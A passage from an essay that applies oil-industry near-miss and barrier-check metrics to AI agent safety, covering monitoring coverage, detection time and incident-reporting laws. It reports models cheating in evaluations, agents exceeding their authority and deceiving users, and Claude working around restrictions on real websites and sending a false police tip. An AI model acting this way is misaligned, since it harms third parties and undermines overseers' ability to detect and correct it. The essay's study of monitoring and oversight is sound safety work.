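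Ordinary cheating causes the opposite error, because a model that cheats may appear to have a skill it lacks. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that it found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the institute's hacking exercises, in which all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules. Overestimating a model's skill is usually the safer mistake, but a developer that cannot tell cheating from skill measures both poorly. Petty cheating is therefore worth reducing even if it is no guide to the chance of a disaster.

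### What would correspond to leaks and barrier checks

The oil industry tracks safety in four tiers, from serious leaks down to how well safeguards are maintained. AI developers could track something similar, though this is a suggestion, not an existing standard.

| Oil industry | AI developer |
|---|---|
| Losses of containment | Unauthorized actions that affected a real outside system |
| Tower overfilled but nothing escaped | Unauthorized actions that a safeguard stopped |
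| Time before a crew notices a kick | Time before staff discover an unauthorized action |
| Share of alarms that work when tested | Share of deliberately planted violations that monitoring catches |
| Overdue inspections | Share of agent runs that nobody monitored |

Some of this information is already public. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, resembles a register of near misses. In 25 incidents, an agent exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR also marks the incidents that came close to the severity needed to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", a copy of a model running outside its developer's control.

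None of the agents on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if somebody had applied it. This is reassuring about the listed incidents, but the list includes only incidents that people found. An agent that had erased the evidence would be missing from it, much as the unreported vapor releases were missing from BP's databases.

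The list also does not give a rate. Eighteen of its incidents come from METR's own tests and the rest from two other sources, so more incidents next year might mean only that more people had looked. A company could calculate its own rate per million agent tasks, but the rate would fall if it gave its agents many more easy tasks, even if the agents had not improved, just as a refinery can lower its leak rate by hiring people. OpenAI avoided this problem in its replayed tasks by giving both models the same work.

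Time to detection would be one of the most useful measures to add, because it measures the safeguards as well as the model. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

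In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so the harm was slight. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the action, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, an October 2026 article in The Business Times. The false tip would add little to a count of incidents weighted by harm, but it would be one of the most important events of the year on a measure of detection time, which matters because a more damaging action might have gone unnoticed for as long.

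Similarly, the most important fact about the Deepwater Horizon's kick in March 2010 was how long the crew took to notice it.

Developers also need to know how much of their agents' work they monitor. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a major part of training, when the review began. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such run for its most capable models.

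Full coverage would not show that the monitoring works, just as finishing every inspection does not show that the equipment is sound. A developer would also have to plant violations and count how many its monitors catch. Following HSE's method, it could pair that result with the number of real incidents it learned of by other means, such as a complaint from a website's owner. If monitors catch 99 percent of planted violations but outsiders keep finding real ones, the planted violations are probably too easy to catch.

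All these measures could become less reliable if companies rewarded low numbers. Anthropic's disclosure drew criticism that a company with weaker monitoring, or less willingness to publish, would have avoided. The refinery whose potential buyers objected to its near misses faced the same problem. Customers and regulators who want companies to report honestly will have to tolerate many minor incidents, at least from a company that finds them quickly and explains what it changed.

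### What laws and the White House accord require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model.

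The California law also requires a company to report a model that deceives the company to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category is closer to a near miss. In this respect the law goes further than the oil industry's public reporting, which leaves each company to track near misses with its own measures.

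The reporting threshold is high, however. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify, since it injured nobody and did not obviously raise the risk of a catastrophe. The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one can still report it on time, and the law gives no direct incentive to detect incidents faster.

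The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A regulator that relied on these reports alone would have a lagging indicator of very rare events, and several years without a report would be weak evidence that the risk was low.

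In the United States, six companies also made voluntary commitments when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

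How much an AI safety audit reveals will depend largely on what its standards require auditors to examine. BP's 2007 audit of the Deepwater Horizon dealt mostly with matters such as scaffolding and tank labels. An AI auditor could similarly confirm only that a company has a safety team, a written policy and a falling rate of false answers. To learn more, the auditor would have to plant violations to see whether the company's monitors catch them, and check how long the company took to find its last few real incidents.
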